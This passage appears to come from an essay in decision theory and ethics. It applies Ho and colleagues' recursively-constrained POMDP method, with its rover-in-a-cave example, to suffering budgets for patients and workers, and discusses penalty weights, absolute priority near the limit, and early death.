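In *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023) study the problem for a decision-maker who cannot fully observe the state. In their example, a rover in a cave chooses between two tunnels. Tunnel A promises more reward, but has a 50% chance of being rocky, which would cause wheel damage of 10. Expected damage may be at most 5. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so after a warning of rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 8. The standard solution may send the rover in anyway,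 because the average over both sensor readings is still 5. Ho and colleagues call this "stochastic self-destruction".

Their solution is to impose the limit again after every history h that can occur under the policy. Without discounting, the condition is

$$W(h) + V_C(h) \le B,$$

where W(h) is the expected suffering so far, given what the decision-maker has observed, and V_C(h) is the expected suffering still to come. After a warning, the rover can no longer enter tunnel A.

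If the hospital observes all suffering exactly, this condition is equivalent to an every-trajectory budget. When care ends, W(h) is the patient's actual total, so the condition requires that total to be at most B. Conversely, if no possible final total exceeds B, the expected total cannot exceed B at any earlier point.

The condition is weaker if the hospital cannot fully observe suffering, for instance because a patient cannot speak. When the rover's sensor reports no rocks, the expected damage in tunnel A is 2, which is within the limit of 5, so the rover is allowed to enter. In one in five of these cases, the damage is 10. A patient's suffering could exceed the budget in the same way after a falsely reassuring test result.

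Ho and colleagues prove that if any policy meets their condition, one of the best policies that meet it is deterministic. As in the derandomisation lemma, each treatment in a lottery must meet the limit by itself, so the hospital can choose the better one.

This argument depends on counting past suffering. In the problem that Zhang and colleagues study, only clients' future prospects count, so a lottery for a generous month can persuade a client to accept a hard month first. Once the client has lost the draw, the hard month no longer affects the decision to stay. Under a lifetime budget the hard month would still count, so the hospital could not use the lottery to make up for it.

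In simulations of a simplified cave, the standard method earned a reward of 12 but broke the repeated limit in 51% of runs. Recalculating the plan after each observation avoided all breaches but earned only 6.1. The method of Ho and colleagues also avoided all breaches and earned 10. Recalculation did worse because the rover set out on a plan that it later abandoned, whereas their method accounts for the later limit from the start.

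Across six test problems, the standard method broke the repeated limit in 36% to 75% of runs, and the new method never did. The loss in reward varied widely. In one version of a task where a rover collects rock samples, the reward fell only from 11.98 to 11.77, but in a larger version it fell from 10.78 to 6.61.

For the rota, the repeated limit rules out the single toss, because the loser's expected total rises to 10 as soon as the coin lands. It also rules out daily coins. After one day, the worker who was on duty has a total of 1 and expects another 4.5, for an expected total of 5.5. It still allows a coin toss to decide who starts an alternating rota.

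### The budget as an allowance

A strict budget protects people who are close to the limit, but it doesn't make a benefit-maximising policy avoid suffering below the limit. If a worker has 4 units of suffering left in the budget on the last day, the policy will assign a task that causes all 4 for a benefit of only 0.01.

Supporters of budgets can answer that a cap sets a maximum and doesn't make the suffering below it acceptable. But the policy takes account of that suffering only if the employer includes it in the objective, for example by maximising benefit minus λ for each unit of suffering while keeping the cap. With λ = 0.1, the last task would score 0.01 − 0.4 = −0.39, so the policy would leave it undone.

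This needs no additional record, but the employer has to decide how much benefit justifies a unit of suffering, which the budget seemed to make unnecessary. The choice can have large effects. In the two-period example with a budget of 8, the strong treatment brings 6 more units of benefit and 6 more of suffering than the mild one. The best policy is unchanged for any λ below 1, but for any λ above 1 it becomes giving everyone the mild treatment, which lowers mean suffering from 8 to 5 and mean benefit from 7 to 4.

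### Absolute priority near the limit

Suppose two workers each have a suffering budget of 60, and one of them has to do a certain task. The first has already suffered 59 and would suffer 2 more from the task, while the second has suffered 10 and would suffer 40 more. Under a strict budget, the second worker must do it, suffering 40 so that the first doesn't exceed the limit by 1. A strict budget would also rule out exceeding anyone's limit by 1 to save a thousand lives.

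The best defence of a strict budget is that a weaker rule would let many small benefits outweigh one person's suffering. Steuwer recalls Scanlon's example of Jones, who is receiving painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for millions of viewers. Their annoyance should not count against rescuing him, however many viewers there are, and a strict budget ensures that it doesn't.

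But this defence doesn't apply to the two workers, since the second worker's burden is not small. Frick faces a similar difficulty. His view gives priority to rescuing one trapped miner over spending the same money on safety for other miners, because none of the others has as strong a claim. If there are 1,000 others and the safety measures would cut each one's risk of death from 3% to 1%, about 20 more of them can be expected to die if the money goes to the rescue. Rüger reports Frick's concession that his view "goes too far" here and must be supplemented by other moral principles. Rüger considers this ad hoc, and points out that the ex post view could make the same exception.

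A budget could include an exception that lets someone exceed the limit only if another person would otherwise suffer at least ten times the excess. The first worker then does the task, because 40 is more than ten times 1, while the television viewers still don't count against Jones. With this exception, the budget no longer holds on every trajectory. The employer also has to compare people before each decision, so it can no longer plan for each account separately. And the exception can apply to the same person any number of times, unless the employer also caps the total excess.

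### Early death

A short life can keep total lifetime suffering low. Suppose a patient has suffered 35 units under a budget of 40. A painful treatment would add 6 units and give the patient ten more good years. Without it, the patient would suffer 2 more units and die within a month. The budget rules out the treatment, which would bring the total to 41, but allows the death, which would bring it to 37.

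One reply is that the budget restricts only suffering, and that the benefit being maximised should include years of life. This helps when both options are within the budget, but not here, because no amount of benefit can justify exceeding it. The hospital needs another rule, and there are at least three candidates.

The budget could grow with age, for example by 0.5 units per year, so that dying early brings no advantage. A person of 80 then has the same limit of 40 as before. But a person of 20 has a limit of only 10, which could rule out a painful treatment that would save their life. And someone who lives to 100 may suffer up to 50 units, so the lifetime total no longer has a fixed cap.

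The hospital could instead count an early death as suffering, for instance as 20 units. In the example, death then brings the total to 57 and the treatment brings it to 41. Both exceed 40, but a hospital that minimises the excess would give the treatment. However, an every-trajectory budget counts all 20 units even if death is very unlikely. If every treatment carries a small risk of death, the hospital cannot guarantee that a patient with fewer than 20 units left will stay within the budget.

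A separate chance limit on early death avoids this. The hospital could require, for example, that a patient's risk of dying early be at most one percentage point above the lowest risk of any treatment. With a chance limit, the best policy may again need a lottery. The two limits can also conflict, as they do for the patient with a total of 35, whose only life-saving treatment exceeds the suffering budget by 1. The hospital has to decide in advance which limit takes priority.
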